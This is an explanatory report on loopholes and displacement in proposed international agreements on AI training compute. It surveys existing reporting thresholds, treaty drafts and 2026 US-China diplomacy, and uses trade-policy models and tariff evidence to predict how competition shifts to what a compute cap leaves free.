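# Loopholes and displacement in international agreements on AI compute and reporting

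## What do agreements on AI compute and reporting limit, and what do they leave free?

International agreements on AI compute are proposed arrangements under which states would limit or report the computing power used to build artificial intelligence. Like many arms control agreements, they would set a numerical threshold for something inspectors can count. As of early December 2026, no state had publicly accepted a binding international cap on the computing power used for AI training. So far there are a few laws with reporting duties, several treaty drafts by researchers, and limited diplomacy between the United States and China. The possible terms of an agreement are therefore fairly well known, but claims about its effects are inferences, mostly from other fields.

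Any agreement on AI compute and reporting covers only some of what goes into an AI system. A company that may not use more computing power can look for better algorithms. If the rules at home are strict, it can rent a data centre abroad. Whether a limit slows AI development or only redirects it depends on how much competition shifts to what the limit leaves free.

### Why drafters choose compute

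Developers build large AI models from algorithms, data and computing power, or compute. Algorithms and data are information, which people can copy. An engineer can remember a training method and use it at a rival firm, and anyone with access to a dataset can duplicate it. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and very few companies can make advanced ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of treaty enforcement for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes an AI chip supply chain dominated by a few companies. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates packaging for AI processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. By watching a few dozen sites, inspectors could in principle follow every new AI chip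 from the factory to the data centre.

Chips already in circulation are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million without a named corporate owner. Nobody could attempt even a partial tracing like this for copies of an algorithm.

Another reason to limit compute is that a developer knows roughly how many calculations a planned training run will take, so an authority can apply the limit before the run starts. A limit on capability would be more direct, since governments are worried about what the finished system can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says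 such a limit would be preferable but rejects it because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

Compute is an unreliable stand-in for capability because the relation between the two keeps changing. Researchers call the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields *algorithmic efficiency*. When it rises, a model under the limit can do what previously only a model over the limit could do. A fixed compute limit in a treaty would therefore allow more capable models each year, even if no one amended it.

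A *negotiable instrument* is a policy or input that states can observe well enough to limit by agreement. A *non-negotiable instrument* is one that the agreement leaves to each state because the parties cannot define it, observe it or agree on it. Compute is the clearest candidate for a negotiable instrument and algorithmic research for a non-negotiable one, though the boundary depends partly on how much intrusion states will accept. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that advances frontier AI, and they propose to check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

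### Units and kinds of rule

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10²⁵ FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a rate, operations per second, and describes hardware. The two relate to each other as distance relates to speed:

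training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × time

Hardware comes in many models, so drafters often measure it in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing speed. Scher and colleagues put the speed of one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Drafters can use these units to write several kinds of rule. A *compute cap* forbids training above a stated amount of compute. A *reporting threshold* is an amount above which a developer must notify or report but may proceed. Some proposals put a licensing band between the two, in which a developer needs permission. Registration applies to hardware instead of training runs. The owner of any cluster of connected chips above a certain size must declare it, whatever the chips are doing.

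Registering clusters helps enforce a cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at the faster 8-bit precision and at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. If the authority knows about every cluster larger than that, a cheat who stays below the registration threshold can still do small training runs, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take too long to be worth starting in most cases.

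These rules change the parties' behaviour only if they set an *effective limit*, which is one below what the parties would have done without it. A cap that no developer planned to exceed is easy to sign and obey.

### The laws in force

The compute thresholds now in law are all reporting thresholds, in the sense that developers above them take on duties and may carry on.

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the main compute thresholds. Once a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may try to rebut the presumption. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

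California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

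New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

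Many capable AI models fall below all of these thresholds. Scher and colleagues give estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were near the frontier in 2025, but by these estimates neither reached even the European threshold.

### What the treaty drafts propose

Treaty drafts go further because they contain bans. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numbers from four of them. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, all from 2025. Koopmanschap also co-authored the last. The table's conversions into H100s are approximate and use the speed given above.

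| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring from | Rules on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | Registration and monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s); ban above 10¹⁹ (10,000) |
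| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s); ban above 10²⁰ (100,000) |

The size thresholds in the two proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti and Aguirre would forbid only training runs above ten times the size that triggers a report in California, while Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above a tenth of the size that triggers a notification in Europe.

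The reasons given for the draft's low training limit are that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, that setting the limit too high could do enormous harm, and that a low limit leaves a buffer against better algorithms. The draft presents its figures as best guesses. Its ban starts below the scale of models that already exist. By its count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of those. No treaty can recall them, so the draft sets a separate, lower limit on further training of old models.

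The MIRI draft also requires much more than notification in its middle band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. States would file a register of their larger clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. A higher cap would spare far more developers these requirements, but it would also allow far more capable models. The choice between a lower and a higher cap depends largely on how dangerous one thinks the next few generations of AI will be.

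### Where diplomacy stands

Actual diplomacy is far from any of this. In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited the White House, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' texts. The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue".

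Analysts writing in War on the Rocks (2026) class both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidents, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The measures have no verification or enforcement, and the analysts say they are not arms control. The incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

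Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese state agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two sides would negotiate them.

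The November understanding concerns the use of AI in war. A state could honour it fully and still train a model of any size. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a domestic, legally non-binding document that Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. It sets out four layers of controls and audits, but the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement them, as a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment points out in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire).

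The companies in the Accord have since agreed to some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The September announcement, the November understanding and the Accord do not cap compute. They contain no FLOP number and no limit on chips, and they do not require either state to declare a training run to the other.

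Company leaders have announced or proposed further limits. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He also set out principles for a federal law. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The delay is Anthropic's decision about its own training, the rest are proposals, and no government has turned any of them into an agreement.

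The United States and China are meanwhile gathering partners separately. The American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on technology supply chains, has 26 signatories, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. A compute agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to deal with the other states in these groups, since any of them could decline to join and remain a *non-party*.

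### Loophole, evasion, displacement, leakage

People use "loophole" and "displacement" loosely for everything that can go wrong with a limit, but it is useful to distinguish the problems because they have different remedies.

A *loophole* is a way to keep competing that an agreement's terms allow. American export controls are a recent example, although they are unilateral rules rather than an agreement. They restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese firms could still use such chips through data centres in third countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes how the Commerce Department tightened the rules on 16 November to stop this.

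*Evasion* is a hidden breach of the terms. A state that signed the MIRI draft and kept a cluster of 5,000 H100s off its register would be evading it. Whether an act is evasion or use of a loophole depends on how the agreement is drafted. Under a simple size rule, an owner who splits a cluster into groups of sixteen chips to escape registration would be using a loophole, but the MIRI draft forbids such splitting, so doing it would be a breach.

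*Displacement* occurs when competition moves from a limited activity to activities, places or methods that are not limited. For example, a laboratory that may no longer carry out one enormous training run could keep competing, without hiding anything or breaking any rule, by spending the money on a thousand small experiments with training methods.

The *leakage rate* is the share of the activity prevented by an agreement that reappears outside the agreement's reach. If a cap stopped 10²⁷ FLOP of training a year among its parties, and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of that training then took place in non-parties, the leakage rate would be 30 per cent. The rate is easy to define for training that moves abroad, but much harder to define when developers replace compute with ideas, because the two have no common unit.

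A cap on training compute, with no other rules around it, would leave at least the following free:

- Better algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could after three years get what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. It might not continue at that pace, since finding better algorithms also takes compute.
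- Any number of training runs below the line. Anthropic's pause is a small illustration: smaller-scale research went on, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time.
- Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can transfer capability at a fraction of the original compute.
- Further training of models that already exist, if the cap counts each run separately.
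- Running models for longer. A system that spends more computation on each question can give better answers with no additional training. Scher and colleagues leave this free even in their own draft, because controls on it would be more invasive.
- Approaches to AI other than today's deep learning, some of which might need far less compute.
- Chips, power stations and data centres. A state could obey the cap and go on building the capacity to break it quickly.
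- Training on the territory of non-parties.
- Putting existing systems to work in armies, intelligence services and companies, where a state may gain more from a model it already has than from a slightly better one.

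## What do models of trade negotiations predict when only some barriers can be limited?

For decades, governments have negotiated trade agreements that could limit only some trade barriers. A tariff is a tax on imports, set as a number in a published schedule, so governments can agree to lower it and check whether a partner has done so. But governments can also keep foreign goods out with *non-tariff barriers*, such as quotas, import licences, product standards or slow inspections at the port. These are harder to limit by treaty, partly because a safety standard that shields a domestic industry can look much like one that protects the public. In the terms used above for AI, tariffs are a negotiable instrument and many non-tariff barriers are in practice non-negotiable.

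A large country can gain by taxing imports, because the tax pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, so foreigners bear part of it. When every country does this, they all end up poorer, so governments want to negotiate. Anderson and Schmitt (2000), in *Non-Tariff Barriers and Trade Liberalization*, describe this as a prisoners' dilemma that governments can escape through a reciprocal agreement.

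But they may not really escape if each of them can put up other barriers afterwards. The most pessimistic view, which economists call the "law of constant protection", is that some other barrier offsets every cut in tariffs. Anderson and Schmitt note that Jagdish Bhagwati used the phrase mainly to dismiss the idea. In 1995, Dani Rodrik raised the related puzzle of why governments negotiate agreements that they know they and everyone else can get round. Yu (1999) takes up this puzzle in *A Model of Substitution of Non-Tariff Barriers*.

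### Copeland's two-stage model

*Strategic Interaction among Nations* (Copeland, 1990) models trade policy as a two-stage game. In the first stage, governments cooperate to set a binding level for a negotiable barrier, such as a tariff. In the second stage, each government alone chooses the level of its non-negotiable barrier that suits it best.

In Copeland's model, negotiators know that after they agree on a tariff, governments will set the barriers that the agreement leaves free in a second stage. They can work out what governments would do in response to any tariff, and they choose the tariff partly to influence those other barriers.

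Copeland found that negotiating over one barrier pushes governments towards less efficient kinds of protection. The countries still end up better off, provided that the negotiated barrier is in use and the two barriers are not perfect substitutes.

Countries can gain from an agreement that makes their policies more wasteful. Yu explains that the high cost of the non-negotiable barriers deters governments from high levels of protection. Suppose two countries cut their tariffs on shoes from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. One of them, under pressure from its shoemakers, then orders a slow inspection of every foreign pair at the port. The inspection raises the price of imported shoes, as the tariff did, but it brings in no revenue and ties up inspectors. To keep out as many shoes as the old tariff did, the government would have to make the inspection very slow and very expensive. It decides that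 this is not worth it and settles for less protection than it had, though in a more wasteful form.

The first condition means that the limit must be effective. If neither country taxed imported shoes, or if the ceiling were far above the tariffs they charged, the limit would not change trade. Consistent with this, Kuenzel (2024), in *Non-tariff Measures vs. Tariffs*, finds that new non-tariff measures are more likely on products where the tariff ceiling leaves little room to raise tariffs.

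The second condition is how well the substitute works. If a port inspection did everything a tariff does, at the same cost to the government, the government would use inspections to restore the old level of protection. Shoes would cost the same and shoemakers would be just as protected, so the law of constant protection would hold.

These conditions are much weaker than a requirement that nothing leak. The countries can still gain when substitution is extensive, as long as it is incomplete. But the result gives only the direction of the change, so an agreement can satisfy both conditions and produce a gain too small to notice.

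Copeland later applied similar reasoning to pollution policy. In *Trade and environment* (Copeland, 2000), countries that liberalise trade without constraining environmental rules end up in a non-cooperative game over those rules, even if the pollution is purely local.

### An example with compute

The simple example below applies the same two stages to AI. It is not part of Copeland's work, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

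Two states compete in AI. Each chooses an amount of compute, *c*, and an amount of unregulated effort, *u*, which stands for everything a compute cap leaves free, such as algorithmic research. Each state cares about its lead over the other and about what the effort costs:

payoff = own (c + u) − rival's (c + u) − (c²/2 + u²/2 + g·c·u)

The squared terms make each further unit of compute or effort cost more than the last. The number *g* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well unregulated effort can replace compute. When *g* is 0, spending on one does not affect the cost of the other. When *g* is 1, the cost is (c + u)²/2, which depends only on the total, so a state does not care how it divides its effort between the two. For values in between, giving up some compute somewhat lowers the cost of unregulated effort, for instance because it frees engineers and money.

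Without an agreement, one more unit of compute improves a state's position by 1 and adds c + g·u to its cost. The state keeps adding compute until the two are equal, so c + g·u = 1. By the same reasoning u + g·c = 1. For any g below 1, the only solution is

c = u = 1/(1 + g)

The rival makes the same choice, so neither state gets ahead and each is left with only its costs, which come to 1/(1 + g). Both would be better off if both did less, but neither gains by doing less alone.

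Suppose the states agree to cap compute at C. If C is above 1/(1 + g), the cap has no effect, because each state would have chosen less than C anyway. This illustrates Copeland's first condition. At g = 0.5, for example, each state would choose 0.667, so a cap of 0.7 would change nothing.

If C is lower than that, each state uses all the compute it may and then chooses its unregulated effort. The condition for that choice is the same as before, with C in place of c:

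u = 1 − g·C

A tighter cap therefore means more unregulated effort. Each unit of compute that the cap removes brings back g units of unregulated effort, so in this example g is also the leakage rate. Putting u into the cost formula gives the cost to each state under the cap:

cost = C²/2 + (1 − gC)²/2 + gC(1 − gC) = 1/2 + C²(1 − g²)/2

With a full ban on compute, C is 0 and the cost is 0.50 for any value of g, but the cost that the ban replaces varies with g.

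| Substitutability (g) | Cost with no agreement | Cost if a cap halves compute | Cost under a full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.542 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.507 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ban saves each state half of its costs at g = 0, a quarter at g = 0.5, a twentieth at g = 0.9 and nothing at g = 1. One would expect the last result from Copeland's second condition. When g = 1, the states do not care how they split their effort, so they give up compute and keep their total effort the same.

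The row for g = 0.5 shows why states only partly replace banned compute when substitutes are costly. Before the ban, each state had a total effort of 1.333, half of it compute, at a cost of 0.667. Keeping that total with unregulated effort alone would cost 1.333²/2, or 0.889. That is too much, so each state stops at an effort of 1.

At g = 0.9, the agreement leaks 90 per cent but still saves each state 0.026. The formula leaves out the burden of running the agreement. If inspections, lost secrets and diplomatic effort together outweigh that small saving for each state, the states would do better without the agreement. Leakage can therefore make an agreement worse than none well before substitution is perfect.

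Most of the benefit comes from the first part of the cut. In every row where a ban helps, a cap that halves compute achieves three quarters of the ban's benefit. The part of the cost that depends on the cap grows with the square of the cap, so cutting the last units of compute reduces the cost least.

### When a ban goes too far, and when a cap does double duty

The example so far treats AI as a pure race, in which anything one state gains the other loses. But a better model can also cure diseases or make a country richer at nobody's expense. Let *s* be the share of each gain that comes at the rival's expense, so that a state loses only *s* times the rival's effort. Each state still gains 1 from each additional unit of its own effort, so it makes the same choices as before. But the two states' gains and losses no longer cancel completely, and a share 1 − *s* of what they produce is a joint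 benefit.

Working through the same steps, the best cap for the two states together is

C = (1 − s)/(1 + g)

In a pure race, s is 1 and the best cap is 0, a full ban. If s is one half, the best cap is half of what each state would use without an agreement. A full ban would then leave the states as well off as no agreement, because the benefits lost from useful AI would equal the gains from avoiding wasted competition. If s is below one half, a full ban is worse than no agreement. The best cap therefore depends heavily on how much of AI competition one considers a struggle for position, which cannot be determined from the trade model.

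The sign of g is also open to question, because trade economists do not agree that tariffs and non-tariff measures are always substitutes. Kee and Xie (2024), in *Trade Policies Mix and Match*, survey the theory and call the relationship unsettled. The two are substitutes in several of the models they cite, but in a recent model by Macedoni and Weinberger they are complements, meaning that a cut in one brings a cut in the other. In that model, lower tariffs reduce the misallocation of production, so governments need less regulation to correct it.

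Something similar could happen in AI. If researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, less compute makes algorithmic research harder, and g may be negative. With g = −0.5, each state in the example would choose 2 units of compute and 2 of unregulated effort without an agreement. A ban on compute would cut unregulated effort from 2 to 1 and each state's cost from 2.00 to 0.50. The sign of g for real AI research is an empirical question, and probably the most important one for anyone who wants to use this kind of model.

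In Kee and Xie's model, a non-tariff measure can reduce harm from consuming the imported product as well as restrict trade, so the government may want it for that reason alone. Some of the effort that a compute cap displaces could also be useful, for example if it went into making existing models more reliable. Counting all displaced effort as leakage would then make the agreement look worse than it was.

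### Negotiators who do not look ahead

In Anderson and Schmitt's model, unlike Copeland's, negotiators do not foresee the substitutes. Two countries each have one firm, and both firms sell the same good in both countries. Each government weighs the benefits to its consumers against the profits of its own firm. While governments are free to set tariffs, they have no reason to use other barriers. Once they have agreed on lower tariffs, some find it worthwhile to impose quotas. When they later negotiate the quotas away, some turn to antidumping rules, which penalise foreign firms for selling at lower prices abroad than at home.

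At each step, the new barrier appears in fewer industries than the one it replaces, and trade as a whole ends up freer. But in some industries the new barriers can more than offset the lost tariffs, so protection rises. Negotiators who ignore the next stage may sign a deal that would leave their countries worse off, while those who anticipate it could reject the deal or write it differently.

The compute example shows how large such a mistake can be. If g is again 0.5 and the negotiators expect unregulated effort to stay at its old level of 0.667 after a ban, they will predict that each state's cost falls from 0.667 to 0.222. It actually falls to 0.500, because unregulated effort rises to 1. The ban is still worth having in this case, but it achieves less than two fifths of the predicted reduction. If the negotiators had agreed to expensive inspections because of the forecast, they could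 easily have made a bad bargain.

The sequence from tariffs to quotas to antidumping rules also suggests that a compute agreement might need several rounds of negotiation. Parties that capped training compute might find after a few years that distillation had become the main way to compete, and then negotiate over that. Anderson and Schmitt's result gives some reason to hope that each round would leave a smaller problem than the last. But the result depends on each new barrier applying to fewer industries than the one before, and AI methods might not follow that pattern.

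### Why a government may want to be bound

In Copeland's model, governments accept limits because other governments accept them too. Limão and Tovar (2009), in *Policy Choice*, give another reason to accept limits, one that applies even to a country too small to affect world prices. Such a country can't gain at foreigners' expense by taxing imports. Its government imposes tariffs because domestic industries lobby for them, and it may want an international agreement to help it resist the lobbying.

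In the model, the government cares about the population's welfare and the favours that lobbies offer, such as turning out voters in a district or lending a politician a jet for a campaign. Each further favour is worth less to the government than the one before. The government first decides whether to accept a ceiling on its tariffs through an international agreement. It then bargains with each industry's lobby over how much protection the industry will get and what the lobby will do in return.

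The government can also use a non-tariff barrier, which raises domestic prices as a tariff does but wastes a share of the revenue a tariff would have brought in. Limão and Tovar call that share φ (phi). With no ceiling on tariffs, the government never uses the non-tariff barrier, because a tariff giving the same protection leaves more for the government and the lobby to divide.

A ceiling on protection shrinks the total benefit that the two sides have to divide, but the government may still gain. Because it can hand over only so much protection, it gives away less in return for the favours it values most, and its share of the smaller total can grow by enough to leave it better off. This requires that favours have diminishing value and that the government does not already hold all the bargaining power. A government that held all of it would take the whole benefit and so lose from any ceiling,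 while one with no bargaining power would be indifferent.

The lobbies respond by asking for non-tariff barriers. If the ceiling is far enough below the tariff the government would otherwise have set, the government grants some of these requests, and it grants more as the ceiling falls. The government can still benefit from the ceiling. But a very low ceiling may reduce the joint benefit so much that the government's larger share does not make up for the loss. A government that would refuse a strict limit can therefore benefit from a moderate one.

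The effect on total protection again depends on how much the substitute wastes. If φ is 0, the substitute is as efficient as the tariff, and total protection returns to its original level. In a numerical example from Limão and Tovar, where the substitute wastes 30 per cent of the revenue, total protection falls by more than 5 per cent and welfare from the product rises by about 1.5 per cent. These figures depend on the other values chosen for the model. The welfare gain is a side effect of the agreement. The government in the model would sometimes sign even if it cared nothing for social welfare, and it would sometimes refuse an agreement that would make its people better off.

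As a rough application to AI, suppose a developer presses its government for permission to train a model above some safe scale. If a treaty forbids this, the government can refuse without having to win the argument each time. The developer may then ask for something else, such as subsidised research or cheaper electricity, and the government may grant some of it. By Limão and Tovar's reasoning, the government could still prefer this outcome to having no treaty.

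That works only under two conditions. First, breaking the promise must hurt the government, as it does in trade because partners can retaliate with tariffs. A non-binding document such as the White House Accord of September 2026 gives a government much weaker grounds for refusing lobbies' demands. Second, lobbies must have limited influence when governments write the agreement. Limão and Tovar say that constraints can still emerge if lobbies bargain over them, provided that the government is in a stronger position at that stage than later. If import-competing lobbies had full control over the terms, there would be no tariff commitments. This is a concern for applying the argument to AI, because the leaders of the largest developers signed the Accord themselves and two of them have since proposed terms for further limits.

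Yu offers another explanation for why governments change instruments, one that doesn't depend on a treaty. In Yu's model, some consumers know that an industry has lobbied for protection, and they punish the government for giving in. How many notice depends on the instrument, because voters may understand a tariff better than a *voluntary export restraint*, an arrangement in which the exporting country limits its own sales. As tariffs become more transparent, the government lowers them, and beyond some point it switches to the less visible restraint. Similarly, some of a shift from compute to other methods after an AI agreement might have happened without the agreement, for instance because giant data centres had become unpopular.

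### Where the comparison with trade is weak

A trade barrier does mostly economic harm. Consumers pay more, the treasury loses revenue and firms waste effort getting licences. When a government uses a wasteful substitute, much of that harm falls on its own country, which is why it holds back. AI development can also endanger people outside both states, who have no part in the bargain. A state that moves from compute to a cheaper but riskier method does not bear the risk it imposes on them, so the deterrent in Copeland's model is missing where it would matter most. If the substitutes are dangerous enough, a cap could save both parties money and still leave the rest of the world less safe.

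AI effort is also partly secret. Exporters usually find out about a new trade barrier when customs officers stop their goods, whereas a state may not know for years that a rival has found a better training method. Secrecy does not change the result in the compute example, because each state's best choice is the same whatever the other does. This follows from the simple payoff, in which every unit of lead is worth the same. If falling far behind would be a catastrophe, a state that cannot see its rival's research has reason to assume the worst and work harder. A cap that shifted competition from data centres, which inspectors can count, to research, which is mostly hidden from them, might then produce more unregulated effort than u = 1 − gC predicts. The model also assumes that states obey the cap, so it leaves out hidden breaches.

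The effects of a trade barrier mostly end when the barrier is removed. If a government drops its port inspection, shoes come in as they did before. But algorithmic discoveries last, so if an agreement capping compute collapsed, both states would keep what they had learned from unregulated research during the cap. They could then run their better algorithms on all their hardware, and might advance faster than they could have when they signed.

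## What happened when earlier agreements limited one thing and left its substitutes free?

Copeland's model predicts that when governments agree to limit one trade barrier, they will partly replace it with less efficient ones. Economists can test this on tariffs, because trade records cover thousands of products in many countries. The evidence on warships, nuclear tests and ozone-depleting chemicals comes only from individual treaties. Their histories show how displacement can happen and how states responded to it, but not how common either is.

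### Tariffs and non-tariff barriers

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiate tariff ceilings product by product. Between 1997 and 2015, the world's average tariff fell from 17.9 to 10.5 per cent on farm products and from 8.8 to 5.4 per cent on other goods, according to UN figures that Niu and co-authors cite. Governments kept much more freedom over non-tariff barriers.

Limão and Tovar tested their bargaining model on about 5,000 products that Turkey imported in 1997. Turkey suited the test because it had accepted WTO tariff ceilings on only about half of its products, so they could compare products with and without ceilings. Turkey had also just formed a customs union with the European Union, which obliged it to adopt the EU's tariffs on imports from outside the union for most goods. Turkey had little say over those tariffs, so they are unlikely to reflect the wishes of Turkish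 lobbies.

Between 1994 and 1997, the share of products with a non-tariff barrier rose from about 2 to about 9 per cent. Nearly all of these barriers required importers to get authorisation first. A WTO ceiling on a product's tariff raised the probability of a barrier by about 6 percentage points, a large increase given how few products had one. The increase was about 13 points for products with a ceiling of zero, and smaller for those with higher ceilings. Ceilings also made existing barriers stricter, by the equivalent of adding about 10 percentage points to the tariff.

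The barriers replaced only part of the lost protection. In industries with a trade association, which are the most likely to lobby, lowering a WTO tariff ceiling by 20 points raised non-tariff barriers by the equivalent of 4 points, a leakage rate of about a fifth. The offset from the EU's tariffs was larger but still incomplete. Limão and Tovar estimate that the barriers wasted about a quarter of the revenue an equivalent tariff would have raised, which made them a costly substitute, as their model requires.

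Products with ceilings may differ from other products in ways that also make barriers more likely. To check this, Limão and Tovar looked separately at ceilings that Turkey had accepted but not yet begun to apply, and found no significant effect. They also predicted Turkey's ceilings from those of five broadly similar countries, and the results held. Turkey's government told the WTO that its barriers protected consumers or the environment. But about half of the barriers were on machinery and transport equipment, and Turkey had none on the 185 products that at least 34 countries had reported regulating for such reasons.

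This is good evidence that treaty limits caused substitution, but it comes from one country in one year. Studies of more countries disagree about where and how much substitution happens.

Many non-tariff measures do not restrict trade, and some even increase it by making buyers more confident. *Trade Policy Substitution* (Beverelli, Boffa and Keck, 2014) therefore counted the complaints that WTO members brought against each other's measures between 1996 and 2011. It included only complaints about new measures, and tested whether they were more likely when the country imposing the measure had already cut its tariffs on the same type of product. Tariff cuts made complaints about food safety and animal and plant health measures more likely against both rich and poor countries. They made complaints about technical rules, such as product standards and testing, more likely only against members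 of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and less likely against other countries.

Beverelli and colleagues argue that a strict standard protects domestic firms only if they can meet it more cheaply than foreign firms can. Firms in rich countries often can, so they ask for stricter standards when they lose a tariff. Firms in poorer countries may prefer looser ones. Food safety is different because a strict standard can be worth the cost even to firms that find it expensive to meet. Beverelli and colleagues also suggest that developing countries may have been removing both kinds of barrier to join international supply chains.

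Complaints are an imperfect measure too, since a government has to notice a barrier and consider it worth a diplomatic dispute.

In *Are non-tariff measures and tariffs substitutes?*, Niu, Milner and colleagues (2018) estimated much higher leakage. They followed 4,949 products in 80 economies every three years from 2003 to 2015. For each product, they estimated the tariff that would restrict imports as much as the non-tariff measures did, and compared it with the actual tariff three years earlier. Lower tariffs led to stricter non-tariff measures, both inside and outside the OECD.

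The proportional increase in non-tariff measures was small, but they were already so much stricter than tariffs that Niu and colleagues call the substitution "fairly complete" in absolute terms. For example, a country with a 10 per cent tariff and inspections equivalent to a 50 per cent tariff could halve the tariff and recover the lost 5 points by making the inspections only a tenth stricter.

The later journal version, *Are nontariff measures and tariffs substitutes?* by Niu, Milner and colleagues, covers 70 economies and reports that substitution did not occur in OECD agriculture. This seems to conflict with Beverelli and colleagues' finding that tariff cuts led to complaints about food safety measures even in rich countries, although the two categories only partly overlap.

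Kuenzel, whose data cover 97 countries and nearly two million measures between 1996 and 2020, found that tariff levels and tariff cuts had little to do with new non-tariff measures. New measures were slightly less likely when a country had more room to raise its tariff before reaching the agreed ceiling. When it could still raise its tariff on a product by 30 percentage points, the probability of a new measure on that product in a given year was about 1 percentage point lower than when it had no room, against an average of about 10 per cent. Beverelli and colleagues found a similar pattern for technical rules, but it disappeared when they left out preferential tariffs, the lower rates that countries charge selected partners.

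The studies probably disagree partly because Kuenzel counts new measures, however mild, while Niu and colleagues estimate how much the measures restrict trade. The choice of comparison also matters. Ronen (2017) points out in *Tariffs and non-tariff measures* that developed countries have lower tariffs than developing countries and also use fewer non-tariff measures, which makes the two look like complements. But a country with few barriers of both kinds can still replace the tariffs it gives up with non-tariff measures.

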